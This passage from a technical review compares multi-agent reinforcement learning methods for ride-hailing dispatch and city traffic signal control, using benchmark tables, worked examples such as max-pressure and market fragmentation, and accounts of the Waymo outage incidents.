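The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the most probable joint action is the matching with the largest total of $\log P_{ij}$, which the Hungarian algorithm can find. Suppose driver A chooses order 1 with probability 0.6 and order 2 with 0.3, while driver B chooses them with 0.7 and 0.1. The product is 0.06 if A gets order 1 and B gets order 2, and 0.21 if they swap. The swapped plan also has a higher product than any plan that leaves a driver without an order, so A gets order 2 despite preferring order 1. If the two drivers drew their actions independently, as CMAT's agents do, both would pick order 1 42% of the time.

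The final step is therefore the same as at DiDi and Lyft, but here each pair's weight can depend on all the other drivers and orders. Two more BERT networks, the critics, estimate the value of the whole assignment. Training adds random noise to the probabilities so that the method tries different assignments, then makes the chosen pairs more likely in proportion to the critics' estimate. In principle, the critics can learn that thirty cars at the airport are worth less than thirty times as much as one car there.

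Zhao and Li found that the multi-agent pre-training, which makes up for the small number of training records a central controller has, was essential. Without it, training failed to converge and the average reward was 10,665, worse than all five rival methods they tested.

Triple-BERT was trained on taxi orders from one half-hour in Manhattan on 17 July 2024 and tested on other half-hours of the same day. Its average reward was 14,730, compared with 13,158 for the best rival, which is the 11.95% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. It served 98% of orders against 94%, and the average pickup took 5.7 minutes against 7.4. Riders spent slightly longer in the car because more of them shared rides. The lead varied a good deal between settings.

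| Test | Triple-BERT | Best rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan taxi orders, same day | 14,730 | 13,158 | 12% |
| Manhattan app-based trips, a full day | 14,330 | 12,557 | 14% |
| Queens, 500 drivers | 5,578 | 5,362 | 4% |
| 6,775 orders, 1,500 drivers | 27,458 | 23,092 | 19% |
| 6,775 orders, 2,000 drivers | 28,273 | 26,207 | 8% |

The last two rows use the same orders, and the lead is more than twice as large in the row with fewer drivers. When there are enough cars for everyone, a poor match does little harm. In Queens, orders are far apart and pickups are long with every method, so better planning helps less.

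Triple-BERT's 11.95% gain is nine times DiDi's, but the two figures are not directly comparable. DiDi measured driver income on real streets, against a method its engineers had already tuned. Zhao and Li measured a reward that combines fares, driver pay and delays, in a simulator where cars travel at 60 km/h. They compared Triple-BERT with five other learning methods, but not with a simple rule such as sending the nearest car.

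The method is fast enough to be practical, taking less than 0.2 seconds on a desktop computer to make a decision for 2,000 drivers and 500 orders. Zhao and Li warn that it is more sensitive to single points of failure than multi-agent methods, because every decision depends on information about all drivers and orders. A method that scores each driver-order pair separately could still dispatch the cars it has data on if the rest of the feed failed.

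### Letting each car choose from its own district

Other researchers handle the size of the problem by dividing it up. In an earlier paper, Zhao and Li (2025) themselves presented decentralised learning as a promising way to handle so many drivers and orders. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Order-dispatching via Order-Vehicle Distribution Matching*, argue for it because comparing every car with every order each second takes too much computation, and because the whole system fails if a central controller does. The computation argument is much weaker now that DiDi solves the matching problem every two seconds.

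Their method divides the city into hexagonal cells, and each car chooses only among the orders in its own cell. It knows how many free cars and orders the cell has and roughly where the orders are going, and it exchanges no messages with other cars. Left to itself, each car would tend to take the best-paid order, and the cars might end up where nobody needs them. Training therefore adds a penalty that grows when the cars are distributed differently from the orders in the next step. If cell $i$ will have a share $p_i$ of the city's orders and a share $q_i$ of its free cars, the penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

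$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

If a city has two cells, with 80% of the orders in the first and the cars split evenly between them, $D$ is 0.19. It falls to 0 if 80% of the cars are in the first cell too. Computing $D$ takes information about the whole city, which the cars need only during training, so the method is an example of centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE).

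Zhou and colleagues tested independent cars in a simulator with DiDi data from three cities, which they divided into 112 to 182 cells. Driver income was 4.9% to 6.5% higher than with nearest-car dispatch. This comparison is weak because the simulator treats all cars in a cell as being in the same place, so the nearest car is a random one. The independent cars were also 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points ahead of an earlier method that, like the deployed systems, learns a value for each driver and then matches centrally. So in this simulator, cars that chose for themselves did at least as well as centrally matched ones, provided that training had taught them to spread out.

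Cells have drawbacks that such a simulator cannot measure. The car closest to a rider may be just across a cell border and therefore not allowed to take the order. Some designs add a layer of coordination to handle problems between cells. Yue and colleagues mention one in which each cell is a worker agent and each group of cells is a manager agent.

Cars that choose their own orders still need something to stop two of them from taking the same one. For deployment, Zhou and colleagues designed a matching system that ranks the orders in a cell by value and gives the top ones to the free drivers. Zhao and Li point out that all dispatch methods need some such central mechanism, including the ones they label independent. In ride-hailing, "decentralised" therefore usually means the software scores each driver's options separately, while a central system still assigns the orders. That system remains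 a single point of failure, whichever method supplies the scores.

### Nine methods in one simulator

Researchers usually build their own simulators, which makes their results hard to compare. The RideGym simulator gives every method the same cars, orders and road network. Zhao and colleagues used it to test four fixed rules and five learned methods with 1,000 cars and Manhattan trips from 14 April 2026. The tests covered a quiet hour with 6,863 orders and an evening peak hour with 11,219. The simulator leaves out traffic jams and accidents.

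All five learned methods score each driver-order pair and then use the scores to match drivers to orders. During training they need random noise to try out new assignments, and Zhao and colleagues found that the type of noise matters as much as the method. One common type gives randomly chosen pairs an infinite score to force them into the matching. This often forces several drivers towards the same order, and the matching step has to discard all but one. Zhao and colleagues instead add a random amount to every score, scaled to how much the scores vary. The table shows the percentage of orders served with each type.

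| Method | Quiet hour, forced pairs | Quiet hour, scaled noise | Peak, forced pairs | Peak, scaled noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDA | 91.0 | 96.5 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| BMG-Q | 94.4 | 97.3 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| MF-DDQN | 83.6 | 97.5 | 71.6 | 80.2 |
| Assignment-Net | 75.4 | 95.8 | 73.7 | 87.2 |
| CV-Net | 87.9 | 96.2 | 75.1 | 79.4 |

Assignment-Net performed worst of the five in the quiet hour with forced pairs and best at the peak with scaled noise. A study that used only one type could have reached the opposite conclusion about it.

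A greedy rule with no learning served 94.0% of orders in the quiet hour and 78.4% at the peak. At the peak, it beat all five learned methods when they trained with forced pairs, and came within two points of four of them when they trained with scaled noise. It also beat Hungarian matching without learned values, which finds the exact best assignment for each minute but served only 74.1% of orders over the hour.

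BMG-Q and MF-DDQN include information about nearby cars in each car's score. This put them about one point ahead of the other learned methods in the quiet hour but gave them almost no advantage at the peak, and simulations with them took about five times as long. Assignment-Net led at the peak because its network tracks the order of stops on each car's own route, which made it better at combining riders going the same way. Its average detour was half a minute, compared with more than two minutes for the others.

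The nine methods tested in RideGym do not include Triple-BERT or any other network that processes the whole fleet at once. Zhao and Li trained Triple-BERT with three types of noise, and it beat the earlier methods with each of them. It did worst with on-or-off noise, which is similar to forced pairs, but they used that type for the main comparison because earlier studies had used it. If the rival methods would have gained as much from scaled noise as the five in RideGym did, the 11.95% overstates the advantage of planning for the whole fleet. The tests also do not show whether Triple-BERT would beat Assignment-Net at a busy hour in the same simulator, or by how much it would beat the greedy rule there.

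## Ride-hailing when the company does not see or command everything

The dispatch systems at DiDi and Lyft, like the methods in RideGym, each work with one company's cars and orders. Many cities have several such companies, and their drivers can turn down trips or keep a rival's app open. Driverless cars don't refuse orders, but they can get stuck. Researchers have estimated the losses from splitting a city between companies and have some figures on refusals. For driverless fleets, the evidence is mostly accounts of days when service went badly.

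### Two companies in one city

Suppose that in one hour 100 riders want to go from the city centre to the airport and 100 want to go the other way. A single company can give each arriving car a rider for the trip back, so no car has to drive empty. Suppose instead that there are two companies, Red and Blue, and each rider picks one by tossing a coin. If Red gets 53 riders to the airport and 47 back, Blue gets 47 and 53. Six Red cars then return to the centre empty, and six Blue cars drive to the airport empty. On average, the split causes about 11 empty trips an hour.

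Séjourné, Samaranayake and Banerjee (2017), in *The Price of Fragmentation in Mobility-on-Demand Services*, define the extra empty driving as

$$\gamma = \mathbb{E}\bigl[RC(\Lambda^a) + RC(\Lambda^b)\bigr] - RC(\Lambda).$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the whole city's demand, $\Lambda^a$ and $\Lambda^b$ are the two companies' random parts of it, and $RC$ is the least empty driving that gets cars back to where riders need them. Séjourné and colleagues prove that if each company's market share is the same everywhere, $\gamma$ follows one of two patterns as the market grows.

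When traffic between two distant areas is balanced, as in the airport example, $\gamma$ grows with the square root of the market. With four times as many riders, there are about 23 empty trips instead of 11, but their share of rides falls from 5.6% to 2.8%. When traffic is lopsided, $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero. If 120 riders go to the airport and 80 come back, a single company has to bring 40 cars back empty. Red and Blue will usually bring back about 20 each, which is the same total. The split adds empty driving only if chance gives one of them more riders coming back than going out, and this adds roughly one extra trip every 50 hours.

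Uneven market shares cost much more than even ones. Suppose Red gets 60% of the riders who leave the centre and Blue gets 60% of those who leave the airport. With 100 riders each way, each company then makes 20 empty trips. Together these equal 20% of all rides, and the percentage stays the same as the market grows. In simulations of growing markets, the extra cost was 10 to 100 times as large with uneven shares as with even ones. Small companies may well create this unevenness themselves. *Strategic Dispatching Equilibrium under Competition in Multi-Regional Ride-Hailing Markets* (Chen and Geroliminis, 2026) models two companies and finds that the smaller one tends to keep its cars in one region until its share of the total fleet passes a threshold.

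Séjourné and colleagues checked which pattern real demand follows using New York taxi trips from May and June 2016, about 335,000 a day, with pickup and drop-off points grouped into 20 to 80 zones. Both patterns occurred, even in successive hours of the same day. The growing pattern tended to be more common with smaller zones, which are closer to how companies pick people up. The model leaves out price competition and drivers who work for both companies.

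Kondor, Bojic and colleagues (2022), in *The cost of non-coordination in urban on-demand mobility*, count extra cars instead of extra driving. They replayed taxi trips from five cities in a simulator that sends the closest idle car to each request, and looked for the smallest fleet that picks up 95% of riders within five minutes. They then repeated this with random samples of the trips, treating a 30% sample, for example, as a company with 30% of the market. The fleet that a company needs is close to a straight line,

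$$N_V = A\,N_T + B,$$

where $N_T$ is its number of trips. The first term covers the busy cars. The second is a reserve of idle cars, spread out so that one is always close to the next rider. Each company needs its own reserve, so every additional company raises the total number of cars by the same fraction of a single company's fleet, $D = B/(A N_T + B)$, with $N_T$ now the trips of the whole city.

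| City | Extra cars for each additional company |
|---|---|
| Manhattan | 2.5% |
| Singapore | 8.5% |
| San Francisco | 37% |
| Curitiba | 67% |

Splitting trips among companies requires fewer extra cars where trips are dense and traffic is fast, and the increase falls mainly on small companies. If three companies in Singapore had 50%, 35% and 15% of the trips, they would need 8%, 16% and 48% more cars than their proportional shares of a single company's fleet.

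The highest figures are probably too high. Outside Manhattan, each dataset covers only one taxi operator, so the simulated city has fewer trips than the real one, and $D$ rises as trips become sparser. The dispatch rule is also basic. When Kondor and colleagues assumed that companies knew all of the day's trips in advance, the split did much less harm everywhere except Manhattan, where the harm was already small.

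Mohammad Vazifeh and colleagues studied New York taxis by linking trips that one car could serve in succession, then finding the smallest fleet that covers them all. *Quantifying the uneven efficiency benefits of ridesharing market integration* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports their finding that two companies need 4% to 6% more cars than one, and three companies 6% to 10% more. These increases are small next to the reduction from coordinating the cars at all. Nature Asia reports that the same method could cut the city's taxi fleet by up to 40% with past data, and by about 30% in real time while still meeting over 90% of demand. With a 40% cut, one operator could replace 100 taxis with 60 cars, and two separate operators would need about 63. So in a place as dense as New York, a company with half the market still gets most of the benefit of central control.

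The split hurts shared rides more, because two riders can share a car only if they use the same app. Wang and colleagues measured this with real Uber, Lyft and Via trips in Manhattan. They found every pair of trips that one car could combine without too long a detour, then chose the pairs that saved the most driving time. Matching across all three companies saved 13.3% more time than matching within each, which amounts to 5% of the companies' daily vehicle hours. This is an upper estimate because they paired the trips after the fact.

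### When an order is only an offer

Drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft are usually independent contractors, who may decline a trip. *Effect of trip attributes on ridehailing driver trip request acceptance* (Tu, Khaloei and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 200 drivers in the waiting area at Seattle's airport. On average, the drivers reported turning down 5.9% of their requests in the previous week, and 32% reported accepting every one. They rejected 24% of the made-up requests shown in the survey.

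Neither figure is exact. Many drivers worried that the companies would use their answers against them, so some may have understated their refusals. Refusing the made-up requests carried no penalty, but drivers told the researchers that refusing real ones can lower their rating, bring a timeout of up to 15 minutes without requests, and eventually cost them their account. They also have about five seconds to decide, and the app may not show the destination. These pressures probably explain part of the gap between 5.9% and 24%. Qin, Tang and colleagues write in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* that DiDi drivers "seldom decline an assignment" because of the company's incentives, but they give no figure.

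Refusals matter mainly because they cluster on unpopular trips. If every offer had the same chance of refusal, a rider would need only 1.06 offers on average at a refusal rate of 5.9%, and 1.32 at 24%. But drivers in the Seattle survey were less likely to accept long pickups and shared rides, and more likely to accept surge fares, trips over 45 minutes and riders with high ratings. A rider far from every car may therefore be refused several times in a row. Riders also cancel, and those who do so after getting a driver usually face a long pickup, according to Qin and colleagues.

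Dispatch software can plan for drivers declining orders if it predicts who will accept. *Optimizing Drivers' Discount Order Acceptance Strategies* (2025) describes a 2017 system that estimated each driver's chance of accepting each order, then searched for the assignment that would fulfil the most orders. The matching weights at DiDi and Lyft also include the chance that a trip goes ahead.

Training for learned dispatchers can also include refusals. In the simulator from *Deep reinforcement learning for the dynamic vehicle dispatching problem* (2023), drivers reject each assignment with some probability, and riders wait only for a limited time. Yue and colleagues give their controller the behaviour patterns of drivers and riders, because either side may go offline before or during a trip.

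*Ride Acceptance Behaviour Investigation of Ride-sourcing Drivers Through Agent-based Simulation* (2023) points out that drivers choose where to wait and when to work, as well as whether to accept a ride. Yet most studies assume that drivers follow every instruction or that the cars drive themselves. Kondor and colleagues write that companies move idle drivers only by offering higher fares where demand is high. A dispatcher that learned to send idle cars across town would be learning an action the company cannot take.

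Drivers who work for two apps cause a different problem. When one company assigns such a driver a trip, the other still counts the driver as free. Whether the driver accepts an order also depends on the rival's current offer, which a company cannot observe directly when it models acceptance.

The same drivers also reduce the empty driving caused by splitting riders between companies. In the airport example, a driver who takes a Red rider out and a Blue rider back doesn't drive empty. The difference between Red's outgoing and returning riders stays within 14 in about 95% of hours, so 14 drivers at each end who are willing to switch would nearly always be enough. With 10,000 riders each way, about 140 would be enough, or 1.4% of the riders instead of 14%. Séjourné and colleagues suggest that cities should require companies to let drivers work for competitors, which some companies forbid in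 certain places. Each company's information would become less reliable, but the city would have less empty traffic.

### Driverless cars in a power cut

A company that owns driverless cars can send them wherever it likes, with no drivers who might turn down a trip to wait for a better fare. Even so, many of Waymo's driverless cars blocked streets in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025). Some stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of the junction, so other drivers had to swerve around them.

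Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's own account. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some responses, which added to the congestion.

A queue like this can build up quickly. If remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and the cars send eight, each car gets a prompt answer. If the cars send twelve, the queue grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait 12 minutes. A support team that is large enough for ordinary days can fail during a power cut because the outage makes all the cars need help at once.

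Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Central control does this well, whereas a company with independent drivers could only have asked them to go home.

*Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after the 2026 Fourth of July fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of battery, and crews had to tow them away. At least two cars elsewhere in the city drove over lit fireworks, and one caught fire. The date of the fireworks was known in advance, so a dispatcher could in principle have charged the cars beforehand or kept them away from the bridge. Once the cars were stuck in traffic, they could not have followed an order to go and charge.

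Both incidents show that a company can own every car and still lack the information or working vehicles that a central controller needs. They were failures of vehicles and remote support, and neither tested a learned dispatcher, so they do not show that a central controller assigns riders badly. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities, and that the cars kept meeting situations for which they had no script.

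### Repairing the broken conditions

Rival companies fail two of the conditions under which a team is equivalent to a single controller, because neither company's observations reveal the whole state and the two do not share a reward. Kondor and colleagues propose a platform, run by the city or a third party, that collects every ride request and lets the companies compete to serve it. This would give everyone the same information about demand, and the most efficient version would also assign riders to cars centrally, whoever owns the cars.

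The companies' separate rewards remain an obstacle. Wang and colleagues note that companies may not want to share rider data, and that a company whose riders are already concentrated in space and time gains less from merging. To divide the gains fairly, they suggest the Shapley value, which averages what each company adds over every order in which the companies could join. Suppose shared rides would save Red 100 vehicle hours a day on its own, Blue 20, and the two together 140. Red adds 100 if it joins first and 120 if it joins second, so its share is 110. Blue adds 20 or 40, so its share is 30. Each share is 10 hours more than the company would save alone, so both have a reason to take part.

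When a driver refuses a trip, the agents no longer carry out the joint action as the centralised-controller assumption requires. The company can account for refusals by modelling the chance that a driver accepts, except when a refusal depends on a rival's offer. In that case, it can only estimate the chance of refusal from the driver's past behaviour. Penalties and bonuses make refusals rarer, but they don't make the driver's interests the same as the company's.

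In the power cut, answers came too late for cars that were waiting to act, and in July the cars could no longer carry out orders. More data at headquarters would not have helped a car already waiting in a junction. Such a car needs a local policy that is safe without a reply, like that of the ambulance crew that treats silence on the radio as a 0. Waymo's main change after the outage moves in this direction by giving the cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. However, the company had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days, and a car that asks for confirmation less often gives remote staff fewer chances to catch its mistakes.

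## Traffic signals across a city network

Traffic signals avoid two problems of ride-hailing. One city department often owns all the signals, so they can share a reward, and there is no driver who can turn down an order. In principle, the department could collect every detector reading and set every light from one computer. Few cities do this, because it is hard and a simple rule that uses only nearby queues already does part of what a central controller would do.

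### Phases, queues and spillback

A phase is a set of movements through a junction that can have a green light together, such as all the traffic going straight on from the north and the south. In one common scheme, a four-way junction has eight possible phases. Each change of phase requires a few seconds of yellow and all-red light while the junction clears. A cycle is one round of the phases, and the offset is the time between the start of green at one junction and at the next. With the right offsets, a group of cars can pass several junctions without stopping.

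Signals usually detect traffic with inductive loops, wires under the road surface that register a vehicle above them. As Wang, Abdulhai and Sanner (2022) point out in *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View*, a loop is reliable but covers only one spot. The controller has to estimate queue length from the vehicles that cross the loop.

Neighbouring signals affect each other because the cars that one releases soon arrive at the next. If each waiting car takes up 7.5 metres, a 90-metre street has room for 12 cars per lane. An upstream signal that releases one car into a lane every two seconds fills it in 24 seconds. If the downstream signal stays red longer than that, the queue reaches back into the upstream junction and can block cross traffic. This effect, called spillback, can spread around a block until each queue blocks the one behind it.

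A city network therefore fits the team models well, with one agent per signal and a shared penalty for every waiting vehicle. One test network, a grid of 7 by 28 junctions in New York, has $8^{196}$, or about $10^{177}$, joint actions. This size alone does not rule out central control. If the value of a joint action were a sum of terms for pairs of neighbouring signals, a controller could find the best joint action by eliminating signals one at a time across the narrow side of the grid. This would take at most about 3.3 billion checks, or about three seconds at a billion checks a second. Finding accurate values for those terms would be much harder.

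A more basic obstacle is that part of the state is hidden. A driver's destination determines which queue the car will join next, but loop detectors don't record destinations. So even with a detector in every lane, the problem is an MPOMDP, not an MMDP. In practice, controllers replace destinations with average turning shares, such as 30% of cars turning left.

### How cities divide the decision

SCOOT, which British researchers developed around 1980, is a centralised adaptive system for traffic signals. Detectors upstream of each signal report to one computer, which predicts the queues and shifts the timings in steps of a few seconds. It adjusts one junction's green times, one offset or one area's cycle length at a time instead of searching for the best joint action. This keeps the computation small.

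In SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, a higher-level computer sets the timing framework for a group of junctions, and each junction's controller adjusts its green times within it. Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *CoordLight*, describe SCATS as a widely deployed, closed-source system that selects from a set of predefined signal plans.

In SURTRAC, a system from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, junctions plan their own green lights from the vehicles they detect, with no central optimiser. Each junction also sends its neighbours a forecast of the vehicles heading their way, which they include in their own plans. Information from further away can reach a junction only by passing from one junction to the next.

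Most American systems are layered too. *Alleviating Traffic Congestion*, Fang and Sadeh's report on a project with the traffic-signal supplier Econolite, says 90% of systems in the United States are "closed-loop". In these systems, a traffic management centre sets the policy, a master controller in the field coordinates a small group of junctions, and each junction's local controller makes limited decisions of its own.

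It is hard to say how much each of these designs improves traffic on real streets. Wang and colleagues write that newer methods reportedly outperform SCOOT and SCATS but lack cross-evaluation and field tests. The simulation studies below compare learned controllers with fixed timings and simple adaptive rules, not with the systems that cities have bought. The SCATS field studies that Fang and Sadeh review concern interruptions to normal signal operation. One found that the gains from SCATS held up when buses had priority, and another found that SCATS could shorten the recovery after a signal clears the way for a train or fire engine.

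### Max-pressure control

Pravin Varaiya showed in 2013 that signals can achieve one important goal without a central controller. His max-pressure rule gives each phase $\phi$ a score,

$$P(\phi) = \sum_{a \in \phi} c_a \Bigl( q_a - \sum_{b} r_b\, q_b \Bigr),$$

and the junction turns on the phase with the highest score. Here $a$ is a movement that the phase serves, $q_a$ is the number of cars waiting to make it, and $c_a$ is the rate at which they leave on green. The second sum covers the movements $b$ that those cars can make at the next junction, with queues $q_b$ and turning shares $r_b$. The term in brackets is the pressure, which is the queue behind the light minus the average queue ahead.

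Suppose 12 cars wait to go south into a street where 9 are already queuing, and 8 cars wait to go east into a street where 1 is queuing. Cars leave at the same rate in both directions. The pressure is 3 southbound and 7 eastbound, so the eastbound cars get the green although fewer are waiting. A green for the southbound cars would mostly move them from one queue to another.

The proof tracks the sum of the squares of all the queues. Moving one eastbound car changes the two eastbound queues from 8 and 1 to 7 and 2, and the sum of their squares falls from 65 to 53. Moving one southbound car changes the queues from 12 and 9 to 11 and 10, and the sum falls only from 225 to 221. The rule therefore picks the phase that reduces the sum of squares fastest. The citywide reduction is a sum with one term for each junction's phase, so the best local choices together make the best joint action, as in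 CMAT's "argmax collapse" theorem. Here the sum comes from how traffic flows, not from a trained network. A central controller that maximised the same reduction using all the city's data would set the same lights.

Max-pressure keeps the average queues finite for any demand strictly within the range that some controller could handle, a result of Varaiya's restated in *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (Zhu and Tan, 2026). For example, suppose each direction can discharge 1,800 cars an hour on green. If 900 southbound and 720 eastbound cars arrive every hour, they need green 50% and 40% of the time, which leaves 10% for yellow lights. If 1,000 and 900 arrive, they need green 106% of the time in total, and no controller could stop the queues from growing.

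The result does not guarantee short queues. Two controllers can both keep up with demand while drivers wait much longer under one of them. The bounds on local policies in large teams limit the loss relative to a fully informed optimum, but max-pressure has no such bound on delay. A central controller could still save drivers time, for example by arranging green waves, without increasing the number of cars the network can carry.

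### Where the guarantee fails on short streets

Varaiya's model assumes that any number of cars can queue on a street, which is often false in a city centre. Suppose 30 cars on a main road are waiting to enter a full street that holds 12, while 10 cars on a side road are waiting to enter an empty street. The pressures are 18 and 10, so the rule gives the main road a green light that no car can use. Because no cars move, the rule repeats this choice until the signal ahead lets the full street drain. If the cars at that signal are also blocked by a full street, the rule can keep the jam in place.

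One remedy is to replace $c_a$ with the rate at which cars can actually leave, which is zero when the street ahead is full. Zhu and Tan use such a reduced rate in their model and limit how long any phase can stay red, to 180 seconds in their tests. Queues on streets of limited length cannot grow forever, so their theorem bounds the number of vehicles waiting to enter the network. The theorem still assumes that successive greens let some traffic through within a limited time. This assumption excludes lasting gridlock, the failure that short streets make most likely.

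Switching also takes time, which the plain rule ignores. With a decision every 15 seconds and three seconds of yellow after each change, a junction that changed phase every time would have a green light only 80% of the time. Zhu and Tan treat the lost time as a bounded disturbance in their proof, but losing 20% of the green time is a large loss on a nearly full network.

### Learned controllers against the simple rule

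CoordLight is fully decentralised in both training and use. Each signal is an agent that chooses one of eight phases every five seconds. Its network takes as input the stopped, entering and leaving vehicles in each lane, and the number and position of those still moving. It also receives the same information from up to four neighbours and learns how much weight to give each. During training, the critic also receives the neighbours' current actions, which helps it estimate how much an agent's own choice contributed.

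On the New York grid, average travel time was 748 seconds with CoordLight, 1,180 with max-pressure and 1,507 with fixed timings. SocialLight, an earlier decentralised method that also considers neighbouring junctions, reached 772 seconds. With about 50% more traffic, average travel time was 1,039 seconds with CoordLight, 1,107 with SocialLight and 1,536 with max-pressure. Learned signal control can therefore beat max-pressure by a wide margin on 196 junctions, even when each signal observes nothing beyond its neighbours.

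However, CoordLight was trained separately on each traffic pattern it was tested on. *CROSS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers the harder case of patterns not seen in training. Its decentralised method groups traffic situations into a few learned types and activates different parts of its neural network for each. The method was trained on three artificial road networks and then tested, without further training, on five traffic patterns from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou, all of which are also in CoordLight's tests. The table gives average travel times in seconds.

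| Traffic pattern | Max-pressure (CoordLight tests) | CoordLight | Max-pressure (CROSS tests) | CROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 274 | 199 | 288 | 314 |
| Jinan 2 | 245 | 198 | 285 | 310 |
| Jinan 3 | 246 | 191 | 277 | 303 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 289 | 248 | 332 | 356 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 349 | 251 | 325 | 356 |

CoordLight beat max-pressure by 14% to 28%, while CROSS did 7% to 10% worse than max-pressure. The gap between CROSS and max-pressure was larger for delay. On the first Jinan pattern, drivers lost 26 seconds with max-pressure and 53 with CROSS. On the hardest artificial grid, where CROSS had trained, it completed 1.04 trips a second, compared with 0.61 for max-pressure. The learned methods in both papers did best on traffic they had trained on, whereas max-pressure needs no training and so has no learned behaviour to adjust when traffic changes.

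The two halves of the table are not fully comparable. The papers used different simulators, and the CROSS figures count only completed trips. The max-pressure baselines also differ in how much green time they can lose to phase changes. A signal that changed phase at every decision would show green 60% of the time in CoordLight's tests, where two of every five seconds would be yellow, and 77% of the time in the CROSS tests. A learned controller can learn to hold a phase to avoid this loss, but the plain max-pressure rule does not account for yellow time. Part of CoordLight's lead may therefore come from its short decision intervals, which put max-pressure at a disadvantage.

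### How far each signal needs to see

Rezaali, Yazdani and Abdoos (2025), in *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of the amount of shared information more directly. They divided a simulated grid of 21 signals into regions, and all the signals in a region shared one neural network, which learned from their pooled experience. In one version, each signal also received a summary of queues and spillback across its region. In another, it also received detailed data, but only from its immediate neighbours within the region. Two further versions used only local data. The table compares the average waiting time, in seconds, under these four versions and under an actuated signal, which extends a green while cars keep arriving.

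| Traffic | Region-wide data | Neighbours' data | Own data, shared network | Own data, separate networks | Actuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 38 | 28 | 32 | 36 | 34 |
| Heavy | 65 | 68 | 73 | 67 | 76 |
| Heaviest | 76 | 95 | 94 | 400 | 91 |

In light traffic, region-wide data made the signals perform worse than actuated ones. Rezaali and colleagues suggest that regional averages hid the few places where queues were forming. In the heaviest traffic, queues spilled over several junctions and the regional summary became useful. The separate networks performed poorly in these conditions, and their results varied hugely between runs.

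In Rezaali and colleagues' figures, not all the learned methods beat the actuated signals in both light traffic and the heaviest traffic, although the text says they consistently do. The paper describes execution as decentralised, and the trained signals do choose their phases separately. In the region-wide version, however, each signal still needs current data from every junction in its region, so each region uses information much as a small central controller would.

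Rezaali and colleagues describe two designs that use a single controller. In the first, by Yi and colleagues (2022), one neural network takes in the traffic at every junction and sets every signal. The second, CODER (2020), trains an agent for each district and adds a global agent that combines the districts' value estimates to choose the joint action. The CoordLight tests, the CROSS tests and the regional experiment do not include a controller of this kind, so they do not measure what complete information would add to neighbourhood information.

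The nearest comparison is between methods that use different information during training. In *Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Applied to Multi-intersection Traffic Signal Control*, Ault and Sharon ran general-purpose multi-agent algorithms on simulated streets in Cologne and Ingolstadt, Germany. On the larger Ingolstadt network, only three methods converged, and all three trained each signal independently. In the smaller Cologne region, one centrally trained method that sums the agents' separate value estimates did about as well as the best independent learner. On a Cologne corridor with short distances between signals, where coordination should matter most, no method beat a fixed timing plan.

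This is weak evidence against central control. Two of the centralised methods failed on every task, probably because Ault and Sharon had not tuned the methods' settings to traffic, and the strongest independent learner had a better description of the lanes and a local reward for each signal. But the results do show that extra information in training does not guarantee coordination, even with as few as three junctions.

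### Learning to mix two rules

In Zhu and Tan's method, Com-MP, the max-pressure rule still controls the lights, and learning only sets the balance between two versions of it. One version calculates pressure from queues measured by road detectors, and the other from the travel times of connected vehicles, which transmit their positions. At each decision, a neural network shared by all the junctions picks a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for the second version, and the junction turns on the phase with the highest combined pressure.

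The theorem covers any such weights, even if they differ between junctions and change constantly, provided they don't depend on future information. As long as the theorem's assumptions hold, a badly trained neural network can make drivers wait longer but cannot make the queues grow without limit. Training uses a central critic that receives a summary of the whole road network, but afterwards each junction needs only its own data.

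In simulations of 45 junctions in Qinzhou, China, the average delay was 193 seconds with the queue rule, 178 with the travel-time rule, 175 with the best fixed mix and 163 with Com-MP. Com-MP served only 0.3% more vehicles per hour than the queue rule, as expected in theory if both rules already kept up with demand. It learned to rely on queues where they were long and on travel times where many connected vehicles were present.

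Com-MP also transferred better than CROSS. On 28 junctions in another city, Lianyungang, the Com-MP network trained in Qinzhou had an average delay of 167 seconds, compared with 192 and 172 for the two rules on their own and 163 for a Com-MP network trained in Lianyungang. Com-MP probably transfers well because each junction's max-pressure rule already handles the street layout, which leaves the network little to learn.

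### Detectors and data links

Most research on learned signal control assumes that the traffic data it needs is available. Fang and Sadeh cite a review that found 67% of papers named no source for their agents' traffic data. Loop detectors wear out, cameras do poorly at night and in bad weather, and agencies place their detectors differently. Coverage and quality therefore vary between junctions, so a central controller would combine good data from some places with guesses about others.

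Zhu and Tan measured the effect of such gaps. Com-MP's average delay was 177 seconds with detectors at only 10% of the junctions and 164 seconds with detectors at 90%. They also simulated detectors that missed vehicles on 30% of the lanes. When the share of vehicles missed on those lanes rose from 10% to 50%, delay rose from 194 to 221 seconds under the queue rule, but only from 164 to 168 seconds under Com-MP. Com-MP was less sensitive because it had a second source of data. However, 20% to 40% of vehicles in these tests were connected, and Fang and Sadeh describe the real share as low.

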